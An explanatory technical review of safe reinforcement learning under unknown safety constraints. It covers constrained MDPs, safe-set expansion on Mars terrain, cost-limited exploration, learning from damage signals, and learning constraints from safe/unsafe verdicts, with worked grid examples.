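# Learning Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning Environments

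## What it means for a safety constraint to be unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the task is going. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. But a reward for finishing a task can omit other things that matter. For example, a robot rewarded for delivering parcels quickly may knock somebody over on the way. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must earn their reward while meeting a safety requirement, called a constraint. Usually the designer specifies the constraint along with the task. A constraint is unknown when people will judge the agent by it but nobody has given it to the agent in advance. The agent then has to infer the constraint from evidence.

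### Rewards, costs and limits

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones, so that the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Since the policy and the environment may involve chance, one policy can produce many returns. The agent therefore maximises the expected return, the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

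A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) for each step and a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

There may be several costs, each with its own limit d. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. In their account, a human selects each limit.

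The limit d applies to the average total cost across runs. Suppose each step in lava has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and d is 0.1. A policy that steps into lava once every ten runs meets the limit exactly. For this reason, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) write in *RECREG* that CMDPs are often inappropriate where safety is highly critical.

A hard constraint requires that the agent enter forbidden states with probability zero. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways of writing a constraint. The strictest requires the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. They also show that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A limit of d on expected visits therefore caps the chance of an accident at d, and a limit of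 zero amounts to a hard constraint. The actual chance of an accident can be well below this cap. For example, an agent that falls into lava in one run out of a hundred, and then spends 20 steps there, averages 0.2 visits per run, but its chance of an accident is only 0.01.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish hard from soft constraints by their threshold, which is usually zero for a hard constraint. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such a conservative bound may lead to poor reward, and in a sufficiently random environment there may be no policy that satisfies it.

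### Labels and traces

To write a rule such as "stay out of lava", a designer needs a vocabulary for describing states. A safety proposition is a safety-relevant, true-or-false statement about a state, such as "this cell is lava". The labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. In the grid below, an agent starts at A1, has to reach A4, and moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right.

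| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | start | lava | plain | goal |
| **B** | plain | water | carpet | plain |
| **C** | plain | plain | plain | plain |

The three safety propositions here are lava, water and carpet. L(A2) = {lava}, L(B2) = {water}, L(B3) = {carpet}, and every other cell has the empty set ∅. A cell with soaked carpet would have the label set {water, carpet}, and three propositions allow eight label sets. Labels can also describe things other than terrain. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an underwater vehicle whose state includes the position of a school of fish. The label "fish" applies when the vehicle and the fish are in the same place.

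A trace is the sequence of label sets that the agent meets along its path. The straight route through A2 takes three moves and has the trace ∅ {lava} ∅ ∅. A route through row B takes five moves and has the trace ∅ ∅ {water} {carpet} ∅ ∅. The third route, along row C, takes seven moves and meets no labels. On the row B route, the agent can go from the carpet up to A3 or along to B4. The trace is the same either way, so no rule about traces can tell those two paths apart. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) show a similar pair in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. They record a label only when it changes, so two adjoining water cells count as one event and a trace cannot show how long an agent stood in water.

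The grid also shows the effect of the limit d. Suppose lava is forbidden outright, every move earns a reward of −1, every step in water has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. With d = 1, the best policy goes through the water and arrives in five moves. With d = 0, it avoids the water and takes seven. With d = 0.5, it chooses between the two routes at B1 with equal probability, for an average of six moves. Optimal policies in a CMDP may have to randomise in this way, and the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example.

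### What the agent may not know

An agent may not know the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities P. In *L*LM* (2024), the agent moves on an 8×8 grid where wind pushes it downwards with probability 1/32, whichever action it takes. An agent that doesn't know about the wind could know exactly where the lava is and that it must keep out, but still walk along the upper edge of a lava pool until a gust pushes it in.

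The agent may instead lack the labelling. For example, it may know that lava is forbidden and observe that it is in cell A2, but not know that A2 is lava. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) hides the labels of a 4×4 grid from its algorithm, which receives only the robot's sequence of states. The algorithm has to recover a task rather than a prohibition, but it lacks the same knowledge.

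Alternatively, the agent may read every label correctly but not know which ones matter. The robot in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) can sense lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. It is already programmed to recharge and to avoid lava, but it lacks the rule "do not recharge when wet", which concerns the order of events. A human operator conveys this rule with five demonstrations. In the small grid above, the labels alone do not determine whether the trace ∅ ∅ {water} {carpet} ∅ ∅ is harmless, breaks a ban on water, or breaks a ban on crossing the carpet with wet wheels.

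Finally, the permitted cost may be unknown. The agent knows that water is bad but not how much of it the designer will tolerate, and in the grid that limit determines which route is right. Asking people to rank pairs of runs may not reveal the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) explains that two cost distributions can produce identical rankings but have different expected values, so that one meets the limit and the other exceeds it.

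Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning in "unknown" environments treats only the dynamics as unknown. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee safety in what they call unknown MDPs, where the transition function is unknown. They use sampled transitions to build, around each unknown probability, a set of values that contains the true one with high confidence. They then compute a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions likely to break a given safety rule, for the worst case within those sets. The labelling function and the safety rule, a logical formula about traces, are both inputs. Goodall and Belardinelli cover three levels of knowledge about the dynamics: exact probabilities, probabilities estimated from data, and no transition model. At every level, the method starts with the labels and an automaton,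 a small state machine that recognises each forbidden sequence.

Those guarantees are strong, but they cover only the rule that somebody supplied. If the shield's formula omits water, the shield will never stop the agent from entering it, and the proof will still hold. Learning the dynamics does not reveal a missing rule either. An agent could estimate every transition in the grid perfectly without learning that there is a constraint involving the carpet.

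### Why designers cannot always write the rule down

Some safety rules are hard to write down because they depend on too many conditions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a highway, where a small gap between cars is acceptable in good weather with slow, dense traffic, but must be larger in bad weather with fast, sparse traffic. An experienced driver adjusts the gap without using a formula and would have trouble producing one. In addition, the person who knows the hazard often can't write a formal specification. Watanabe and colleagues describe a deep-sea mission for which a roboticist and a domain specialist would otherwise have to define the objectives and the execution plan in detail.

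People also forget to state constraints. *L*LM* centers on an example in which designers tell a robot to avoid lava and eventually reach a recharging tile, but forget to say that it must dry off before recharging if it gets wet. Their demonstrations imply the missing rule. In the experiments, neither the written description nor the demonstrations were enough on their own to identify the correct rule consistently.

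Ray and colleagues address a broader objection to constrained reinforcement learning. Critics say that somebody still has to write the cost function and that a mistake there can make the agent unsafe, so the difficulty has only moved from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjecture that a learned prohibition will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Their reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but in making it they concede the critics' main point, that a CMDP can represent a safety rule but provides no way to obtain one.

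### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

If the safety rule is unknown, a designer cannot enforce it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe and then running ordinary reinforcement learning. To penalise water, for example, the designer must already know that water is unsafe.

Choosing λ is awkward even when the rule is known. In the grid, the route through water now earns −5 − λ and the dry route earns −7, so the agent wades if λ is below 2 and stays dry if λ is above 2. At exactly 2, both routes and every random mixture of them are equally good, so the coin toss that d = 0.5 requires is never the only optimal policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that even with the best possible weights, the combined reward can have many optimal policies that do not solve the original problem. In *State Augmented Constrained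 Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same difficulty in a three-state task, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third. Choosing between the available actions with probability one half solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so.

The critical value of 2 is the number of extra moves the detour takes, seven instead of five. Leahy and colleagues likewise interpret their penalty multiplier as the number of extra steps an agent may take to avoid a bad region. A different map would need a different value. More generally, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that suitable weights depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know at the start.

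OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives a plainer example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a task outside reinforcement learning in which a neural network had to reach a set level of sparsity. A search over fixed penalties had to solve the problem seven times, whereas a constrained method can reach the target by solving it once. They also argue that constraints help with accountability, because relaxing a stated limit is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

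Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for convex problems in which the right weights are known, and in the grid any λ above 2 enforces a hard ban on water. But Ray and colleagues warn that with a very large penalty the agent may fail to learn anything. They add that a fixed penalty, even one that eventually yields a safe policy, does not account for the need to stay safe during training.

### Where the evidence comes from

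An agent that lacks the rule has three main sources of evidence about it. A measured signal is a number from the environment, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle. It is informative, but the agent may have to approach the hazard to get it. A verdict is a judgement that a step or a whole run was safe or unsafe. Verdicts are simple to give but carry little information, a single bit each in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), so the learner may need many of them, including some about unsafe behaviour. A demonstration is a recorded run by an expert who respects the constraint. The agent risks nothing by studying it, but expert time is expensive and some demonstrations reveal very little, so the algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) chooses the start and goal states.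 Inferring constraints from demonstrations, known as inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), also usually requires knowing the expert's reward. Without it, a detour could mean that the expert was avoiding the water or just preferred the longer way.

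## Learning a constraint by measuring safety while exploring

Suppose the agent receives a safety reading at each state it visits, such as the slope of the ground under a rover. Let g(s) be the safety of state s and h the threshold that g(s) must not fall below. The agent knows h but can measure g(s) only by visiting s, so it has to decide whether a new state is safe using only readings from nearby states.

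### Growing a safe set

Safe-set expansion assumes that the designer supplies a starting set of safe states, because otherwise the agent's first move might be unsafe. It also assumes that the designer supplies a maximum amount M by which safety can change from one cell to the next. A safety function with such a limit is called Lipschitz continuous, and M is its Lipschitz constant. If the agent measures a safety of g at one cell, any cell n steps away must have a safety of at least g − M·n.

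Suppose the agent explores the row of cells below with a perfect sensor, a threshold of 0.5 and a maximum change of 0.2 per cell.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True safety** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The agent starts at cell 1 and measures 0.9. Cell 2 must be at least 0.7 and cell 3 at least 0.5, so the agent certifies both as safe. Cell 4 could be as low as 0.3, so the agent doesn't enter it yet. It walks to cell 3, measures 0.7 and certifies cell 4. At cell 4 it measures 0.5, which is too low to certify cell 5, so it stops. It never enters cell 5, which is unsafe.

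With a noisy sensor, the agent must use a lower confidence bound, a value that the true safety exceeds with high probability. If the reading of 0.9 has a margin of 0.1, the lower bound is 0.8. This certifies cell 2 but not cell 3, so the agent must measure cell 2 before it can go on to cell 3. It will never certify cell 4, because the lower bound at cell 3 would have to reach 0.7, which is the true safety there. Guarantees for noisy exploration therefore include a small tolerance ε.

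Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP. It models safety with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and a standard deviation for every state, including those the agent has not visited. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the safety of every state. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so the certified set never shrinks.
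2. Certify each state whose safety must be at least h, given the lower bound at some state in the current safe set and the maximum change M.
3. Add a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one step from that set and can return through certified states.
4. Find the "expanders", the safe states where a reading as high as the upper bound would certify something new.
5. Take the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, and measure there.

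The rounds end when no expanders remain or all their gaps are at most ε.

The return check in step 3 is necessary because a safe state can have no safe way out. A rover may roll into a crater without breaking any rule about climbing, then be unable to leave because every way out is too steep. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) likewise requires every policy used during learning to remain safe indefinitely, since stopping just before an unsafe state is not a solution.

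Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, it has certified every state that a safe explorer could reach and certify with tolerance ε. The proof assumes that the agent knows the transitions, that the transitions are deterministic, and that the designer can bound both the noise and the roughness of the safety function.

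### Tests on Mars terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. They based the test on a rover that can climb slopes of up to 30°, and cautiously set the threshold at 25°. Safety depended on the difference in height between neighbouring cells, so the rover could safely go down some slopes that it could not climb.

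In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of a crater. Without the return check, the rover soon got stuck. With the return check but no safety threshold, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe action, as did a rover that moved at random. A version without expanders was safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

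In these runs, Turchetta and colleagues fixed a confidence parameter that the theorem requires to grow, and they certified states directly from the Gaussian process instead of using M as the proof does. They explain that guaranteeing safety over many steps makes the agent very conservative, because every step beyond the known safe set uses up some of the permitted failure probability. The experiment is good evidence for the return check and the expanders, but the 1 − δ guarantee does not apply to it.

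SafeMDP maps the safe region without regard to any task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a reward that is also unknown at the start. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set and then maximises reward inside it. In the second phase, the agent plans as though each state gave the highest reward plausible under the data, which leads it to visit promising states and check them. Wachi and Sui prove that the agent stays safe in both phases with high probability and that, after a bounded number of steps, its policy is close to the best one within the region it could safely learn.

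Mapping the whole region wastes time if good rewards lie near the start. Wachi and Sui therefore added an early-stopping test, ES². It assigns uncertified states their highest plausible reward and certified states their lowest. If the best plan still stays inside the certified set, more exploration cannot improve it, and the second phase begins. A variant called P-ES² also accounts for the chance that an uncertified state is unsafe. P-ES² has no proof of near-optimal reward, but the safety guarantee still holds.

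On a 40 by 30 grid of Mars terrain, Wachi and Sui compared each method's reward with that of an agent given full information in advance. SafeMDP achieved 34% of that agent's reward. SNO-MDP achieved 49% without early stopping, 78% with ES² and 81% with P-ES². None of the methods took an unsafe action. Early stopping therefore added more reward than the second phase did on its own. The confidence parameters were constants, as in the SafeMDP experiment.

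The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes CoLSafe-MDP, which instead uses a weighted average of nearby readings. This average takes the same time to update however many readings there are. The method also needs fewer assumptions about the safety function, essentially just a known M. But averaging over cells up to a distance λ away can produce an error as large as M·λ, which more data will not remove. In the row of cells above, averaging over immediate neighbours gives a margin of 0.2 even with a perfect sensor. An estimate of 0.9 then guarantees only 0.7 and certifies cells one step away instead of two.

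On a 40 by 40 grid of Mars terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but 1,979 cannot be the number of distinct safe cells, because the grid has only 1,600 cells and a sixth of them were unsafe. They also had to change SNO-MDP's settings to reproduce its earlier results, and its single violation may be due to that tuning. The gain in speed is more convincing, since it follows from the design of the estimator. However, Murali and colleagues say that their method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations, and therefore more data.

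### Keeping an average cost below a limit

In a CMDP, the agent may take some unsafe steps as long as their expected cost stays within a limit d. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs, which it observes with noise. Their limit applies to the long-run average cost per step. The algorithm, C-UCRL, averages the rewards and costs observed for each action in each state, and adds the same margin to both averages:

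√( log(C·t³/δ) / 2N(s, a) )

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, t is the time elapsed, and C is a constant that depends on the size of the problem. The margin shrinks as N grows. Adding it to the reward makes the agent optimistic about rarely tried actions, while adding it to the cost makes the agent pessimistic, so it uses those actions only as much as a high estimate of their cost permits.

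With these adjusted values r̃ and c̃, C-UCRL computes y(s, a), the share of time that the agent should spend on each action in each state:

maximise Σ r̃(s, a) y(s, a) subject to Σ c̃(s, a) y(s, a) ≤ d

The shares must add up to 1 and be consistent with the transition probabilities. Since y can divide the time in a state between several actions, the resulting policy can be random. Each episode begins with a fixed number of steps under a safe baseline policy that tries every action now and then. The computed policy then runs for longer in each successive episode. In the tenth, it runs nine times as long as the baseline.

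Zheng and Ratliff prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit. They also show that the total reward lost through learning grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T steps, so the average loss per step tends to zero. The agent may still enter a hazardous cell on any particular run.

One of Zheng and Ratliff's test grids has two routes from an origin to a destination. The agent earns a reward of 1 on arrival and then returns to the origin. The northern route crosses steep cells with a high cost, and the western route is slower but safer. The constraint limits how often the agent may step onto steep ground, and the best policy divides trips between the two routes. C-UCRL started from a baseline that chose each route half the time and converged to the best mixture. For comparison, they ran an algorithm that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost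 from the reward. It settled on one route, so it either broke the limit or gave up a lot of reward. Fixed penalties fail in the same way in the small grid with lava and water.

Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested C-UCRL on two similar grids, using a random baseline in place of a safe one. C-UCRL did not violate the constraint while learning, but it took longer to find the best mixture than an algorithm that deliberately underestimates costs and so may violate the constraint.

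Provodin and colleagues also tried a grid in which the fast route pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it. Both algorithms learned the safe route and stayed on it, although the limit allowed some trips by the fast one. The other algorithms, which did learn to mix the two routes, used posterior sampling, which draws one plausible set of transition probabilities at random and plans as if it were true. They do not prove that the posterior sampling algorithms stay within the limit during learning.

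C-UCRL also depends heavily on its baseline. Zheng and Ratliff acknowledge that if the baseline gathers too little data, the pessimistic costs may leave no policy that satisfies the limit. In practice, they keep running the baseline in the first episode until it satisfies the limit under those costs. The designer must therefore already have a policy that is safe and varied enough to try everything.

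### Learning from damage

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, give the agent much less information: a signal D that is 1 if a step causes damage and 0 otherwise. The signal is at least specific about timing, whereas a verdict on a whole trajectory would leave the agent to work out which step was at fault. The agent keeps a table B(s, a), which starts at zero everywhere, and after each step to a new state s′ it makes the update

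B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + maxₐ′ B(s′, a′)

The logarithm is zero if there is no damage and minus infinity if there is, in which case the agent permanently removes the action from its permitted list. Because of the last term, if the agent has already ruled out every action in s′, it also rules out the action that led there. It can therefore learn to turn back several steps before a dead end.

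This method needs no safe starting set, transition model or assumption of smoothness, but the agent has to cause damage to learn what is harmful. In the experiment, the agent crosses a maze to a goal worth 10 points, and bumping into a wall counts as damage. Castellano and colleagues trained 1,000 Assured agents and 1,000 that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action. Both kinds learned the maze at a similar speed. The Assured agents' violations levelled off, while the Q-learning agents kept hitting walls because they continued to take some actions at random.

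The shortest path goes through a narrow corridor where two of the four possible moves hit a wall. Some agents settled on a longer, open route instead. Castellano and colleagues attribute this to the many unsafe actions in the corridor, which make it tricky to learn. Moving along the corridor causes no damage, so the table B does not rule it out. These agents probably reached the goal by the open route first, so their reward estimates favoured it and only an occasional random move could take them back towards the corridor. Somebody who saw only the final path might conclude that the agent had learned a ban on the corridor, when it had not explored the corridor enough.

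The update is also strict when damage depends on chance, because a single accident permanently removes an action, however unlikely the accident was. If every action carries some risk, the agent will eventually have no actions left. This follows from Castellano and colleagues' definition of safety, which requires the probability of damage to be exactly zero.

### Where the assumptions fail

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for slopes and temperatures but a poor one for a single deadly cell. Suppose that plain ground has a safety of 0.9, lava has a safety of 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The agent stands on plain ground next to lava. If the designer sets the maximum change M to 0.2, the agent certifies the lava as at least 0.7 and walks in. If the designer sets M to its true value of 0.9, the agent cannot certify any neighbouring cell and never moves. The agent is stuck whenever M is above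 0.4 and can enter the lava otherwise. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration without prior knowledge is impossible if safety can jump in this way.

Murali and colleagues argue that M can be easier to estimate from data than the roughness bounds that Gaussian processes require. But data from safe, gently varying ground cannot reveal a sudden hazard the agent has not yet met. A longer-range sensor is more useful. In a synthetic test of SNO-MDP on a 20 by 20 grid, Wachi and Sui let the agent read the safety of neighbouring cells as well as its own. Such an agent could detect lava next to it without assuming anything about smoothness.

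Even if safety does change smoothly, unsafe states can cut off safe ones. In the row of cells above, cells 6 and 7 are safe, but the only way to reach them is through cell 5, which is unsafe. An agent that starts at cell 1 and avoids unsafe cells will never reach them, however much data it collects. SafeMDP is guaranteed to explore all of the safely *reachable* region, and SNO-MDP is guaranteed to be near-optimal compared with policies confined to what it could safely learn. Both guarantees can hold even if the agent misses a much better reward beyond cell 5. An agent that learns from damage, like those in *Assured RL*, might find that reward, but only by breaking the constraint.

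Safe-set expansion leaves a few cells unexplored, which is acceptable if one violation would destroy the robot. There is little reason to accept its restrictions when violations do little harm, as in a simulator.

### Practising first and falling back

One response is to let the agent make its mistakes somewhere harmless. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained an agent for 4,000 episodes in a 10 by 10 practice grid where it could collide freely with a moving obstacle. They marked the states from which it collided within two steps and trained a classifier to recognise these states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them. The best classifier was right 92% of the time.

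They then placed agents in three new 15 by 15 grids. Whenever the classifier flagged a state, a hand-written policy took over, moved the agent out of the obstacle's path and waited. With Q-learning, the share of training episodes that ended in a collision fell from 13–29% to 3–6%. With SARSA, a related algorithm, it fell from 9–17% to 1–3%. Some of this improvement may have come from the ability to wait, since only the hand-written policy had a "do nothing" action.

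A detector of this kind needs no safe starting set in the new grid. It also handles sudden hazards if they resemble those in the practice grid, because it uses a state's features rather than readings from surrounding cells. Entezami and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can make mistakes, and that a suitable practice environment may be hard to build and a reliable safe policy hard to define. A more basic limitation is that the designers had already decided that collisions were unsafe, so the agent learned which situations lead to a known kind of harm rather than discovering an unknown constraint.

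A second approach replaces the safe starting set with a cautious policy, which the designer might get from a simulator or existing data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) does this with an algorithm called SOOPER, in which the agent checks each action before taking it. The agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy from then on. If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy.

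The agent does its riskier trial and error in a learned simulation, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over. This gives the agent an incentive to find plans that never need the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, even though the agent starts without knowing the dynamics. They also ran SOOPER on a physical robot, and it outperformed other safe exploration algorithms on standard benchmarks. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees, such as SafeMDP and SNO-MDP, are hard to scale beyond small discrete problems.

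SOOPER still assumes that the dynamics, reward and cost are smooth, with known Lipschitz constants, and it needs a cautious policy that already meets the limit. The theory also assumes that the cost function is known, because the agent has to calculate the cost of states it visits only in simulation, which it could not do if it did not know, for example, that water was forbidden.

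## Learning from safe and unsafe verdicts

Often nobody can measure safety as a number, but a person watching a run can still judge whether it was safe. A safe verdict means that every step was safe, while an unsafe verdict means only that at least one step was unsafe, and a run may have a thousand steps. Working out which steps were unsafe is called the credit assignment problem.

### Finding the step at fault

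Suppose an evaluator objects to water in the small grid with lava, water and carpet, but says only whether each run was safe. The agent crosses the water at B2 and the carpet at B3, and gets an unsafe verdict. It then takes the dry route along row C and gets a safe one, so the cells that the two runs share must be harmless. Only the water and the carpet could have caused the unsafe verdict. A third run goes along row C and steps up onto the carpet from C3. It is also safe, so the carpet is harmless and the water made the first run unsafe.

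This kind of elimination works in a small grid with an infallible evaluator. A robot with continuous positions and speeds rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so it needs a statistical method. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposes one called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). A neural network estimates p(s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. A run is safe only if all its steps are safe, so the probability that a run is safe is the product of its steps' probabilities, p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

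The obvious way to train the network is to make the observed verdicts as likely as possible. For an unsafe run, this means maximising log(1 − p₀p₁p₂…). But a product of hundreds of numbers below 1 is practically zero. If an untrained network outputs 0.5 at each of 500 steps, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Chirra and colleagues found that the training signal then vanished or exploded. They therefore maximise a different expression:

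log(1 − p₀) + log(1 − p₁) + log(1 − p₂) + …

RLSF in effect labels every step with the verdict of its run and trains the network to classify single steps. Many of these labels are wrong because most steps in an unsafe run are harmless. But harmless steps also appear in safe runs, while unsafe steps never do, so with enough data the network can usually tell them apart. Ideally, its estimate for a step is the share of that step's appearances that were in safe runs. RLSF treats the step as unsafe if this share is below one half.

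Suppose the agent makes 10 runs through the water and over the carpet, 4 runs that reach the carpet from C3, and 20 dry runs along row C.

| Cell | In safe runs | In unsafe runs | Estimate | RLSF's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1 (plain)** | 24 | 10 | 0.71 | safe |
| **B2 (water)** | 0 | 10 | 0 | unsafe |
| **B3 (carpet)** | 4 | 10 | 0.29 | unsafe |
| **C2 (plain)** | 24 | 0 | 1 | safe |

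RLSF wrongly labels the carpet unsafe because the agent usually crossed it after wading through water. Strict elimination would have labeled it safe after one safe run. However, counting tolerates evaluator mistakes better. If the evaluator wrongly labeled two of the ten wet runs safe, RLSF would estimate 0.2 for water and still treat it as unsafe, whereas strict elimination would permanently label it safe.

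Chirra and colleagues prove that if the verdicts are perfect and cover every state, the cost RLSF learns is never below the true cost, so a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. But excess caution can persist, because once the agent avoids the carpet, it stops collecting the verdicts that could show that it is safe. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this is partly why their agents became too conservative when RLSF stored only recent feedback. Raising the cost limit slightly improved results on one task, but the guarantee fails if the increase exceeds the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

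### How many verdicts the agent needs

To reduce the evaluator's work, RLSF asks only about runs that contain enough novel states. It converts each state to a short binary code, so that similar states share a code, and counts a state as novel if its code has not appeared in any run the evaluator has seen. Queries become rarer as the agent settles into familiar behaviour. With about 1,950 queries, this rule outperformed methods that had a budget of 2,000 and picked runs at random or by the network's uncertainty.

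Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios. On seven of the robot tasks, the evaluator gave one verdict per run of 500 or 1,000 steps and judged an average of about 650 to 4,200 runs. In one of these tasks, a robot must circle an area without crossing its side boundaries. RLSF violated this constraint on 1.9% of steps. Two methods that imitate approved runs violated it on 11.4% and 35.2% of steps, although they received a verdict on every run. On seven of the full set of eleven robot tasks, RLSF earned at least roughly 80% as much reward as the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost.

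Verdicts on whole runs were not enough for the other tasks, so the evaluator judged every step. Some of these tasks had small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly. In the driving scenarios, an untrained agent drove so badly that every long stretch would have been unsafe, and the network would have learned nothing from the verdicts. In one task the evaluator judged 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each, or almost 8 million steps. No person could supply that many verdicts, and in all the experiments a script computed them from the true cost. Although the results are good evidence that the learning method works, they are therefore weak evidence that people could teach an agent this way.

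Chirra and colleagues also learned a cost function for the boundary rule with a simple robot and used it, without further feedback, to train a more complex one called Doggo. Doggo's violation rate was 0.18% with the learned cost, compared with 0.63% with the true cost, but it earned less reward with the learned cost. This partly supports the conjecture by Ray and colleagues that learned prohibitions transfer well, though the test changed only the robot's body and kept the same task.

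RLSF does not prevent violations during training. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) presents an algorithm that aims to avoid every unsafe action from the start. It asks for verdicts on single actions between episodes and looks for situations where the remaining hypotheses about safety disagree. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) prove that their agent takes only safe actions throughout each episode with high probability. To prove this, they assume that a fairly simple statistical model describes which actions are safe. Verdicts on whole runs can also reveal rules about timing. The algorithm in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers a temporal formula from runs labelled safe or unsafe.

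### When the permitted cost is also unknown

RLSF assumes that the cost limit is known and that a single unsafe step makes a run unsafe. A real evaluator, however, might tolerate two steps in water but not three. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) drops both assumptions and assumes only that a run that has become unsafe stays unsafe.

The network processes a run step by step and keeps a summary of what has happened so far. At each step it outputs a factor q between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. If the factors for four steps are 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, the prediction is 0.5, and the third step accounts for the entire drop. The cost of a step is −log q, which is zero when q is 1 and rises as q falls. Because the summary covers earlier steps, the network can assign a higher cost to the third step in water than to the first.

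The designer then chooses how often runs should be acceptable. For a target of 90%, the agent must keep its expected total cost below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This turns the problem into an ordinary CMDP. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, so if the predictions are accurate, at least 90% of runs will be acceptable.

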